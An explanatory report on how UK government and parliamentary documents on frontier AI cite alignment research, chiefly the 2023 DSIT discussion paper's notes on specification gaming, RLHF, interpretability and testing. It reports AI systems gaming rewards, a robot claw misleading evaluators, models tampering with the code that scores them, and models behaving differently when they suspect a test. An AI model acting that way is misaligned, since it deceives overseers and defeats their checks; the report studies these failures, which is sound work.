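# Alignment research cited in UK parliamentary and government reports on frontier AI

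## The documents, and how to read their citations

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A system whose goals or behaviour don't match is misaligned. Alignment research is the study of why AI systems acquire unintended goals, how to prevent this, and how to detect it. Since 2023 the UK government and Parliament have published several reports on frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The reports cite alignment research to explain why such models are hard to make safe, but they differ a good deal in which research they cite and how they describe it.

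Ministers released the first three government papers a week before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's event page, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, lists two aims: to consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and to discuss how countries could reduce them by acting together. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes the papers. One was a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. Another covered security risks to 2025 and drew partly on intelligence assessments, which outside readers cannot check. The third, from the Government Office for Science, looked ahead to 2030. The summit's agenda included loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems. Alignment research bears more directly on this risk than on a government's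 other concerns.

### What alignment researchers study

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper, defines alignment a little differently in its glossary, as the process of bringing a system's goals and behaviours into line with human values and intentions. A system may do exactly what its developer intends and still violate the values of nearly everyone else, and the definition leaves it unclear whether that system counts as aligned. The paper also treats discrimination by a biased model as an alignment problem, because the developers did not intend it. That is a fair inference, though it would make much of the literature on algorithmic bias count as alignment research. Under either definition, five strands of work come up repeatedly.

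The specification problem is the difficulty of describing an intended goal precisely enough that an AI system does not pursue a different one. For example, a customer-service model rewarded for ending calls quickly may learn to hang up on customers.

In goal misgeneralisation, the developers set the right objective but the system learns the wrong one. For example, a robot trained to carry rubbish to a bin that always stands by the door may keep carrying rubbish to the door after the bin is moved. The discussion paper's glossary has an entry for plain "misgeneralisation", which covers any system that performs well in one context and badly in a new one. Its example is a classifier that has seen mostly white cats and labels a black cat a dog. The classifier performs its task badly in the new setting, whereas the robot competently pursues the wrong goal. Anyone who meets the word in an official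 text has to work out which kind of failure the writer meant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a partial solution to the specification problem. People often cannot write down what makes an answer good, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The obvious weakness is that raters sometimes reward answers that only look good.

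Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They need to do this because developers specify only a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that do not map neatly onto human concepts.

Evaluation means giving a model inputs and observing what it does. Much of it has little to do with alignment. Testing whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, for example, measures a capability. Only tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives its operators when deception would serve its goal, give evidence about whether its goals are the intended ones.

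### Who writes the documents, and with what authority

None of the documents makes policy, but they fall short of it in different ways.

*Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper, came from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its landing page states that it was written for the summit and does not represent government policy, though Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, presented its release as the first time any country had formally summarised the risks. The outside panel that reviewed the paper included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF. According to a disclaimer in the paper, the panel's members only offered comments and the text does not represent their views. The web page is now dated April 2025, but the only change it records is an added annex on scenarios for 2030.

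The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper opens with the words "Not a statement of government policy." The office's staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, and the staff warned that many of the paper's references were preprints, which are released before peer review. They had little choice in a field that moves this quickly, but a citation in the paper doesn't guarantee that other scientists have checked the work.

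A select committee is a group of MPs, peers or both who investigate a subject and report on it. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, ministers and others on the government payroll cannot sit on one. Committees choose their own inquiries. They have formal power to call for people and papers, but they cannot use it to compel ministers and have little means of enforcing it against anyone else. Almost half of Commons committees shadow a government department, while Lords committees take up specialist subjects and have more time to examine them, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Joint committees, such as the one on human rights, draw members from both Houses. Committee reports contain recommendations, and they are the only documents described here that the government has undertaken to answer. It is meant to reply within about two months, though the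 Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer.

Parliament also has its own research staff. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is best known for POSTnotes, four-page summaries based on a literature review and interviews, and reviewed by outside experts. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, its authors and its head decide what to include, and they do not normally update a briefing afterwards, so a POSTnote reflects the literature at the time of writing. The two House libraries write for members dealing with current parliamentary business. The Lords Library publishes briefings on every major item of business in the chamber, according to the House of Lords Library's *Research Briefings* page. The Commons Library often includes a range of views on controversial topics, but these are not the Library's own, according to the House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy*.

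The AI Safety Institute (AISI) does research as well as citing it. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. It replaced a temporary Frontier AI Taskforce. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to drive foundational safety research, and to pass information between government, companies and academics. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no say over what companies release. Its planned evaluations for loss of control covered both what models can do and what they tend to do, so only some of them count as alignment research in the strict sense.

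AISI also houses the secretariat for what became the International AI Safety Report. The countries at Bletchley agreed to the report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the writing. The report's remit was to summarise existing research without recommending policy. It is a UK report only in that the UK commissioned and hosted it.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime that excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work would not change. On bias, this is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate.

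In rough order of date, the main documents are these:

- August 2023 and May 2024: interim and final reports on the governance of AI, from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee
- October 2023: the discussion paper and the Government Office for Science paper
- 2023 onwards: briefings by POST and the two libraries
- February 2024: a report on large language models, from the Lords Communications and Digital Committee
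- May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026: the interim, first and second International AI Safety Reports
- December 2025: AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*
- 2026: a report on AI from the Joint Committee on Human Rights

### Two routes for research

Government writers cite research in notes. The discussion paper has more than 270 of them, but their variety makes its sources harder to trace. Some only define a term. Others point to company announcements, newspaper articles or blog posts, and a few cite forthcoming work that a reader at the summit could not have looked up.

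Committees mostly cite witnesses. A committee publishes its terms of reference, invites written submissions, and then questions some of those who wrote in, usually in public. According to the UK Parliament's *Select committee inquiries*, the transcripts usually follow soon after, and members generally agree the final text by consensus. The report's footnotes point to an answer in a transcript or a paragraph in a submission. If a researcher tells the committee that models trained on human approval learn to flatter, she may be summarising her own published experiment without naming it. The report then cites her testimony but not the experiment. To find the experiment, a reader has to follow the footnote to the transcript and then search her publications, with some guesswork about which one she meant.

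The two routes overlap. The Government Office for Science also relied on interviews, and its paper uses the phrase "it was suggested to us" to support one claim about what models can do, without naming the source. POST interviews people too. So if a paper is missing from the references, that is weak evidence that its ideas are missing from the text, and the evidence is weakest for committee reports.

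### Four roles for one paper

Where there is a reference, the next question is what the writer used it for. In an invented example, a team trains a language model on human ratings and finds that the model learns to hide its mistakes from the raters in one out of five long tasks. When the team adds a second model to check the first, the hidden mistakes fall by half. An official could cite the team's paper in any of four roles.

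| Role of the citation | What the official might write |
|---|---|
| Established finding | Models trained on human ratings hide their mistakes from people. |
| Unsolved problem | Nobody yet knows how to stop models from hiding their mistakes. |
| One side of a dispute | Some researchers expect AI systems to deceive their overseers; others doubt that laboratory results carry over. |
| Technique | Developers can use a second model to catch mistakes that the first one hides. |

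The paper could be used to defend all four sentences, but they leave very different impressions. The first omits that four in five tasks went well, and the last omits that the checker missed half of the hidden mistakes. The third presents a measurement as an opinion. A minister who read only the last sentence might reasonably conclude that developers had the problem under control. The footnote would be identical in all four cases, so readers have to work out the citation's role from the sentence it is attached to.

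Some citations are hard to classify. The discussion paper's notes twice cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The first citation supports the statement that training on human preferences has known limitations and may not scale to highly advanced systems, which is close to the paper's own subject. One could call that an established finding or an unsolved problem, since the finding is that the problem remains unsolved. The second is one of four citations for the broader point that developers who do not understand how a model works internally struggle to change or predict its behaviour.

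*Constitutional AI* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes how to train a model to be harmless using another model's feedback, guided by written principles. The UK government cited it in three notes. One uses it as an example of a current alignment technique, and the other two use it to illustrate how AI-generated data might speed up AI progress. The notes also credit it to three different authors: Bai, Anthropic and Kaplan. Counting references by surname would therefore make it look like three works. Even a count by title would overstate how often it was cited as alignment research, which was arguably only once.

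### What a citation cannot show

A reference shows only that somebody thought a work worth listing. The drafter may not have read beyond the abstract, and it is even less safe to assume that a minister read the note or decided anything differently because of it.

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, distinguished seven senses of "using" it in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Two of them show why citations are an unreliable measure of influence. In her political model, officials have already settled their position and cite research to support it, so the research has changed nothing. In her enlightenment model, ideas from research reach officials slowly and by many routes. The research may change their thinking a great deal, but they can't name a study and so don't cite one. Members of legislatures also use research to reach agreement with one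 another, earn trust, check facts and prepare amendments, and many of these uses leave no citation.

The UK government has itself claimed that the DSIT and Government Office for Science reports "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. It made the claim in its response to the consultation on its regulatory plans, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The claim may well be right, since the countries at Bletchley did agree to a scientific report, but it comes from the government that produced the papers and hosted the summit. It also concerns the papers' effect on an agreement, not whether any alignment study cited in their notes shaped their conclusions. Settling that question would require drafts or interviews with the drafters.

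Timing can help a little in interpreting a citation. Kyle announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The citation is plainly relevant to alignment, but it came after the decision it was used to explain. His officials may have consulted the report when they planned the change, or they may have added the citation later to reassure the committee that the institute had not dropped alignment, and the letter is consistent with both explanations.

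The effect of committee reports is easier to trace, because the government has to respond to them. Each acceptance or refusal is public, dated and tied to a particular recommendation. But ministers may accept a recommendation because it is cheap or because they had already planned to do it, so the research a witness described to the committee may have played no part.

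## The 2023 discussion paper on why safe AI is hard to build and test

Before the Bletchley summit, DSIT released a discussion paper with a section headed "Cross cutting risk factors", on conditions that could make many different risks worse. In the first two pages of that section, the paper argues that nobody yet knows how to build a reliably safe frontier model, or how to check that a model is safe. The notes to those pages (104 to 127 of 279) contain 50 references to 48 works.

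The references in the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) are likely to lean toward evidence of risk. The original PDF is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and DSIT explains in the introduction that it concentrated on evidence for risks, while acknowledging that some experts think some of these risks are overstated. DSIT also stated that the paper was not policy. But in its later response to the consultation on AI regulation, the government described the paper as "our assessment" of what advanced AI can do and what risks it presents. That doesn't make the paper policy, but someone who learned of it from that response could easily take it for the government's settled view.

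The review panel was well placed to catch mistakes in these pages, because several of its members had written works cited in the notes. Sara Hooker's research on interpretability is in note 121, and John McDermid co-wrote the only source in note 114. Paul Christiano helped run one of the experiments in note 105, and he and Yoshua Bengio helped write the evaluation paper in note 125. The UK government thanks the panel for its comments but does not record who suggested which reference.

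Outside commentators who mentioned the sourcing approved of it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said the government's reports synthesised the literature well. That is true of most of these notes, but a few of the references do little to support the sentences they are attached to.

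### Old problems and unexpected behaviour

DSIT's opening claim is that there are many "long-standing technical challenges" to building safe AI systems, evaluating them and understanding their decisions. Note 104 gives one example in support, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that reports no experiment of its own. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sorts the open problems into four areas. Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means detecting hazards, including abilities that a model's developers don't know it has. Alignment here means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks.

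The 2023 discussion paper describes several technical difficulties in alignment. Many of the things people value, such as wellbeing or good judgment, are hard to measure, so developers use a measurable stand-in, or proxy. A system that optimises the proxy hard enough will often score well on it without achieving the goal. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned a high score by going in the wrong direction, catching fire and ramming other boats. Even a well-chosen objective can fail if the system breaks it into smaller goals and pursues one of them at the expense of the objective.

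The agenda is a reasonable source for the claim that these problems are unsolved, since it records the judgment of people who work on them. It is a slightly worse source for "long-standing", because Hendrycks and colleagues applied that description only to some of the problems, including robustness, and argued that the abilities of newer models called for new approaches. Researchers were still working on all four areas in 2026 and had not solved any of them.

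DSIT claims that AI systems often use the actions open to them in ways nobody anticipated, with unexpected and potentially dangerous outcomes. Note 105 gives three examples.

The first is from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), which studied a system that translates between two kinds of image. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, a second turned the maps back into photographs, and training rewarded the pair when the reconstructed photograph matched the original. The researchers hoped this would force the first network to draw informative maps. Instead, it learned to hide the details of the photograph in the map, as a pattern of variation too faint to see. For example, the black dots on one white roof reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed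 that roof as solid grey. When the researchers saved a map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, the second network could no longer reconstruct the photograph.

DSIT describes this accurately, apart from the word "unexpectedly". Chu and colleagues thought the trick less surprising than it first seems. A vast number of photographs, with different roof colours or trees in different places, correspond to the same map, so the networks could not have recovered the original photograph from a map with no hidden information.

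The second example is a simulated robot claw from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better behaviour. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its manipulator between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping, and the evaluators approved. DSIT writes that the AI "learnt to trick the evaluators", and OpenAI also uses the word "trick". The word shouldn't suggest that the robot had any notion of being watched, because training strengthened whatever movements won approval.

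DSIT does not mention that OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The omission makes the failure seem harder to fix than it was, though the fix was specific to that scene. OpenAI also acknowledged a more general weakness, that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

The third and oldest example comes from Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs and keeps varying the best, to try to produce an electronic circuit that would oscillate. One circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up oscillating signals from its surroundings and reproducing them as its output. Bird and Layzell were interested in how evolution produces new kinds of sensor, so DSIT was using their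 result for a purpose they did not have in mind.

All three systems scored well without doing what their designers wanted. They are good evidence that this can happen, but three cases in fifteen years can't show that it happens "often", and none of them did any harm. Each system also had a single narrow task, whereas the passage is about open-ended domains such as free-form conversation. Still, if designers can't anticipate what a map-drawing network will do, they seem even less likely to anticipate what a chatbot will do. More recent evidence supports the claim better. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes models that tampered with the code used to score them.

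### Robustness

DSIT claims that frontier systems are not robust, meaning that they frequently fail in situations unlike their training data. It adds that robustness is a well-developed field with thousands of published papers, but that the problem is still unsolved for every kind of machine learning model. In notes 106 to 113, DSIT cites a survey, several studies in which people got language models to ignore their safeguards, and a comparison of 18 image classifiers. It also cites Wang and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), who trained a program that reliably beat a Go system stronger than any human player, even though amateurs could beat the program.

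The description is fair. Hendrycks and colleagues partly explain why thousands of papers left the problem unsolved. Much of the research studied a simplified version, in which an attacker may change an input only by a tiny, mathematically defined amount. Real attackers aren't bound by that limit, so progress on the simplified problem did not carry over very well to real attacks.

Most of these notes concern users who deliberately get round a model's safeguards, which is misuse more than misalignment. Robustness also matters for alignment, for a reason DSIT did not mention. If developers train one model to maximise the score that another model gives it, training rewards the first for finding and exploiting errors in the second. A learned measure of human approval therefore has to be robust to the system it is training, much as a safeguard has to be robust to a hostile user.

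Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher and co-founder of Aligned AI, thought the paper too pessimistic on this point. He told the Science Media Centre that his company had made substantial progress towards frontier AI that robustly follows human intent, even in situations unlike its training. But he had a product to promote, and the evidence he cited was a news report about CoinRun, a simple video game. Safeguards on commercial models improved over the next three years, but robustness was still an open problem in 2026.

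### The specification problem and RLHF

DSIT writes that "preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals" is an unsolved problem known as the specification problem. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes goal misgeneralisation. But DSIT then explains the problem in the narrower sense. Developers can't write complex goals directly in code, so they have to teach the system indirectly, and it learns the goals only approximately.

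Note 114 cites *Mind the gaps* (2020) for the gaps this leaves. In it, Simon Burton and colleagues, who studied how to assure the safety of autonomous systems, describe a gap between what people intend a system to do and what they specify, and trace its consequences for moral responsibility and legal liability. It is a good source for the sentence, and it comes from safety engineering, where people worried about incomplete specifications long before language models existed.

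Note 115 covers the methods developers use. DSIT describes them as training AI to score highly on "metrics derived from data about human preferences", which accurately describes RLHF without naming it. The first source is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. They proposed learning a measure of success from people's feedback and training the system against it. For tasks too hard for a person to judge, they suggested training other AI systems to help. They subtitled the paper "a research direction", listed obstacles as well as reasons for hope, and didn't claim to have solved the problem, so DSIT is right to cite it for an approach.

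The technique itself had come a year earlier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices between pairs of clips to train agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots, without giving the agents the score. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how OpenAI applied the same approach to language models. For a model that writes summaries, it works like this:

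1. The model writes two or more summaries of the same text.
2. A person reads them and picks the better one. OpenAI hired a small group of contractors for this instead of using anonymous online workers, to get more careful judgments.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each summary a numerical score.
4. Developers adjust the first model so that its summaries earn higher scores. They usually subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from its original way of writing, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything people have judged.
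5. People compare some of the new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, the scores have to be turned into a prediction about which summary a person will prefer. If the reward model gives summary A a score of r(A) and summary B a score of r(B), the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73 per cent, and if A scores three points more, it is about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

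Collecting comparisons can also be quicker than writing out the goal. OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Its researchers then spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

But the formula does not measure whether a summary is accurate. The reward model learns what people chose, so if they chose fluent summaries with mistakes in them, it will give such summaries high scores, which is the same kind of failure that occurred with the claw.

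Note 116 covers the weaknesses in one sentence, on the "known limitations" of existing methods, and cites Casper and colleagues' survey of the problems with RLHF. They examined the method stage by stage, calling a flaw tractable if developers could plausibly fix it by improving RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method or an additional safeguard outside RLHF.

The tractable flaws include evaluators who are biased, careless or malicious, or who can't see everything relevant to their decision. Companies can recruit and check their evaluators better, or show them more. Other flaws are fundamental. People cannot judge work that is too difficult for them, and output that merely looks right can mislead them. A system trained hard against an imperfect reward model will exploit the imperfections. The survey also lists the tendency of some trained agents to seek power.

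The claw shows how close the two groups can be. One reading is that the evaluators lacked a clear view, a tractable problem that the white lines solved. Another is that the system found behaviour that misled them, which white lines can't prevent in general. If a model writes 10,000 lines of code and an evaluator can't tell whether they are secure, there may be no similar aid to give the evaluator.

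DSIT's sentence is accurate but doesn't separate the tractable limitations from the fundamental ones, which matters to a government. If the limitations were all tractable, ministers could reasonably leave them to companies with an interest in better products. The fundamental ones are a reason to fund research into other methods. Casper and colleagues also proposed that companies disclose how they had used RLHF, so that outsiders could audit it. The passage doesn't mention this proposal, though a government could have acted on it more easily than on the rest of the survey. In 2026 developers still trained models on human preferences, usually alongside other kinds of feedback, and the fundamental limitations remained.

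### One paper in three roles

The last source in note 115 is *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic. In the first stage of its method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI system chooses the one in each pair that better satisfies a principle. These choices train a reward model, which the developers use as in RLHF. People write the principles and supply the comparisons used to make the model helpful, but they don't label individual answers as harmful or harmless.

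DSIT used this one paper for three different claims.

| Note | Credited to | What the sentence claims | Role of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Bai | Richer training data may make AI more capable and cheaper to develop | Technique for faster progress |
| 94 | Anthropic | Frontier AI already helps researchers to create training data | Established finding |
| 115 | Kaplan | Developers tackle the specification problem with metrics based on human preferences | Technique for alignment |

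All three are defensible, because the method produces training data without human labels, which a developer who wants to move faster would value as much as one who wants a safer model. The third is the least exact. The method was new in replacing human judgments of harm with an AI system's, so the metric for harmlessness came from the written principles and only indirectly from people's preferences. DSIT's sentence omits that developers had begun to remove people from this part of the process. The practice later became common, and it raises the question of who checks the AI system that does the judging.

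All three names are correct in a sense, since Yuntao Bai is the first author, Jared Kaplan is the last, and both worked at Anthropic. But someone searching the notes for "Bai" would find only the reference about training data and might conclude that DSIT had never cited the paper on alignment.

The references contain other slips. The UK government credits WebGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to browse the web, to Nakano in one note, to OpenAI in another and to Hilton in a third. Notes 123, 124, 126 and 127 give titles without authors. The most likely explanation is that several people compiled the references in a hurry. The slips don't weaken the argument.

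### Whose values

DSIT adds that even a technical solution to the specification problem would leave further challenges, because people's values vary widely. In note 117 it cites four sources for this, two of which address the point directly.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's literal instructions, what the person meant, what the person would want if better informed, or what is good for the person. These can easily conflict. If a man asks for help gambling away his savings, following his clear instruction would not serve his interests. Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it in.

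Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit treat the question as one of economics in *Aligned with whom?* (2022). They call a system directly aligned if it does what its operator wants, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. A trading system that makes its owner rich by destabilising a market is directly aligned but socially misaligned. This distinction would have cleared up the ambiguity in DSIT's glossary definition of alignment, but the drafters did not use it there.

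The other two sources fit less well. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, is about how AI systems and people could cooperate for mutual benefit, which relates somewhat to conflicting interests but isn't mainly about disagreement over values. Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) is a blog post that proposes a remedy in which small groups of citizens would deliberate on difficult questions and developers would train a language model to extend their reasoning to new questions. DSIT cites it only as evidence of the difficulty and doesn't tell readers that anyone had proposed a remedy.

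The word "even" in DSIT's sentence also implies that engineers solve the technical problem first and society then settles whose values to use. But Casper and colleagues, whom DSIT had cited one sentence earlier, listed the inability of a single reward model to represent a diverse society among the fundamental flaws of RLHF. If 60 per cent of evaluators prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, a model trained in the usual way will tend to give everybody the majority's answer. Engineers who train a model this way are therefore choosing whose values count, whether or not they notice it. By 2026 companies had tried public consultation and published principles for their models, but there was no agreed procedure for making the choice.

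### Looking inside the model

On the second page of the passage, DSIT discusses how to tell whether a model is safe. One way is to inspect its internal workings, which DSIT says is hard because the numbers inside a model don't correspond well to human concepts.

The two works cited in note 118 give more grounds for optimism than the sentence does. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues argued that many individual units in an image-recognition network correspond to things people can understand, such as curves or dogs' heads, and that researchers can trace how the network builds one from another. They also found units that respond to several unrelated things, which supports DSIT's claim. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Most of the explanations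 were poor, though some were good. Together, the two works would have supported saying that the mapping between units and understandable concepts is partial and messy.

Note 119 is weaker. DSIT claims there that without mechanistic understanding, meaning knowledge of the internal processes that produce a model's behaviour, it is hard to know how to change that behaviour, "much less how to predict" it. One of the four sources is *LIMA* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, who further trained a language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers, without RLHF. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. *LIMA* concludes that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its initial training, and that the later stage mostly teaches it a style.

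The researchers did not look inside the model, so this is not evidence about mechanistic understanding. If anything, it counts against the claim, because 1,000 examples were enough to change how the model behaved. One could argue that if later training alters only the style, developers may not know how to alter anything deeper, but DSIT does not make that argument. DSIT also cites the paper in note 91 for the claim that better data can make training more efficient, which the paper supports well.

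Note 119 also cites Casper and colleagues' survey of RLHF, a work reporting that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and another reporting that ChatGPT's behaviour changed within a few months. The last two suggest that prediction is hard, but neither attributes the difficulty to a lack of mechanistic understanding. The claim about sudden abilities is contested. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath whose work DSIT cites elsewhere in the paper, told the Science Media Centre that his research offered a different perspective. In his view, these abilities come largely from models' capacity to follow examples in a prompt and are not inherently unpredictable. DSIT notes earlier in the paper that the interpretation of sudden abilities is disputed, but does not repeat the caveat here.

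Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model, much like working out what a computer program does from its compiled code. According to DSIT, the field had so far explained only "a small fraction of behaviours in toy models" far smaller and less capable than those in use. Three of the five works listed in note 120 support this description.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary". They identified 26 components, called attention heads, that are mainly responsible for the answer. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. The researchers tested this explanation by disabling components and measuring the effect,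 and they reported that it still had gaps. DSIT credits the work to Variengien, the second author.

The grokking study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), is by Neel Nanda and colleagues, though DSIT again names the second author, Chan. Grokking is when a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. The researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock. They found that it had learned to represent the numbers as rotations around a circle and add them with trigonometry. This method had been forming gradually while the network's performance on new examples seemed stuck, which matters for anyone who hopes for advance warning of new abilities.

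Anthropic published the last of the five, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, three weeks before the discussion paper. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers studied a layer of 512 neurons in a very small model and separated its activity into more than 4,000 features, each of which responds to something more specific, such as DNA sequences or legal language. People who compared the two found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

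"Toy models" is a fair description of the second and third of these but a little harsh for the first, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 small in 2019 as a working language model, though it was more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. "A small fraction" accurately describes how much behaviour researchers had covered, but not how thoroughly they understood the few cases they had solved. In the grokking study, researchers explained the network almost completely.

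The sentence was soon out of date. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in May 2024, described extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The underlying complaint still held in 2026, when nobody could reliably read a frontier model's goals from its internal workings.

DSIT was also right to warn against an older technique, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same map. A map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't explain what the network learned. But some methods passed the test, and DSIT's statement that such techniques "have been shown to be unreliable or misleading"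 does not separate them from the ones that failed.

### Testing and proof

If nobody can inspect a model's reasoning, testers can observe its behaviour instead. DSIT objects that they can't try every possible input, and that how to extrapolate from the inputs they have tried is an open problem. This is plainly right, but two of the references are about systems very different from frontier AI. Note 123 cites a simple method for spotting when a classifier is likely to be wrong, which is an attempt to reduce the problem. Note 124 cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery and colleagues, who trained software to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The software did much worse with cameras in places it had not seen, partly because it had learned to rely on the background. This clearly shows how a good test result can mislead, but applying it to chatbots,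 as DSIT does, is a plausible inference rather than something the study tested.

The source most directly about frontier models is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. They recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them for harm, and wanted developers to use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. DSIT cites only the section on limitations and hazards, to support the point that models will meet situations that earlier tests did not cover. It represents that section accurately, but this part of its discussion paper uses a work that argued for evaluation as a reason to doubt evaluation, in the same week that the government announced an institute whose first function was to evaluate models. The two positions are compatible, since a test can be worth running even if it can't prove safety, but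 DSIT could have made that clearer.

The passage on evaluation also omits the possibility, especially important for alignment, that a model behaves differently under test than in use. It treats the number of cases as the only difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues had already raised this possibility in the agenda that DSIT cites at the start of the same part. They described simulated organisms that evolved to detect when they were under observation and "play dead", and compared this with the Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. They thought that advanced AI systems might acquire similar habits if deception helped them win human approval. More tests of the same kind would not reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. This was mostly conjecture for frontier models in 2023, but by 2025 it was a practical difficulty, and Anthropic reported that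 Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested.

Formal verification would avoid these difficulties if it could be made to work, because it offers a mathematical proof that covers every input of a certain kind. DSIT acknowledges that researchers can prove "some degree of robustness" to small changes in an input, and cites six papers that do this in note 126. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. They proved that altering each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could not push the network's error rate on the test images above 35 per cent. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. "Some degree" is a fair summary, because the proofs are limited to small networks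 and precisely defined changes.

DSIT also objects that some differences people consider unimportant have a large effect on a model, while some they consider important have little. It cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers rely on patterns that people can't perceive but that do help predict the right label. A classifier that uses these patterns has still learned the task it was given, but with information its designers would not have chosen.

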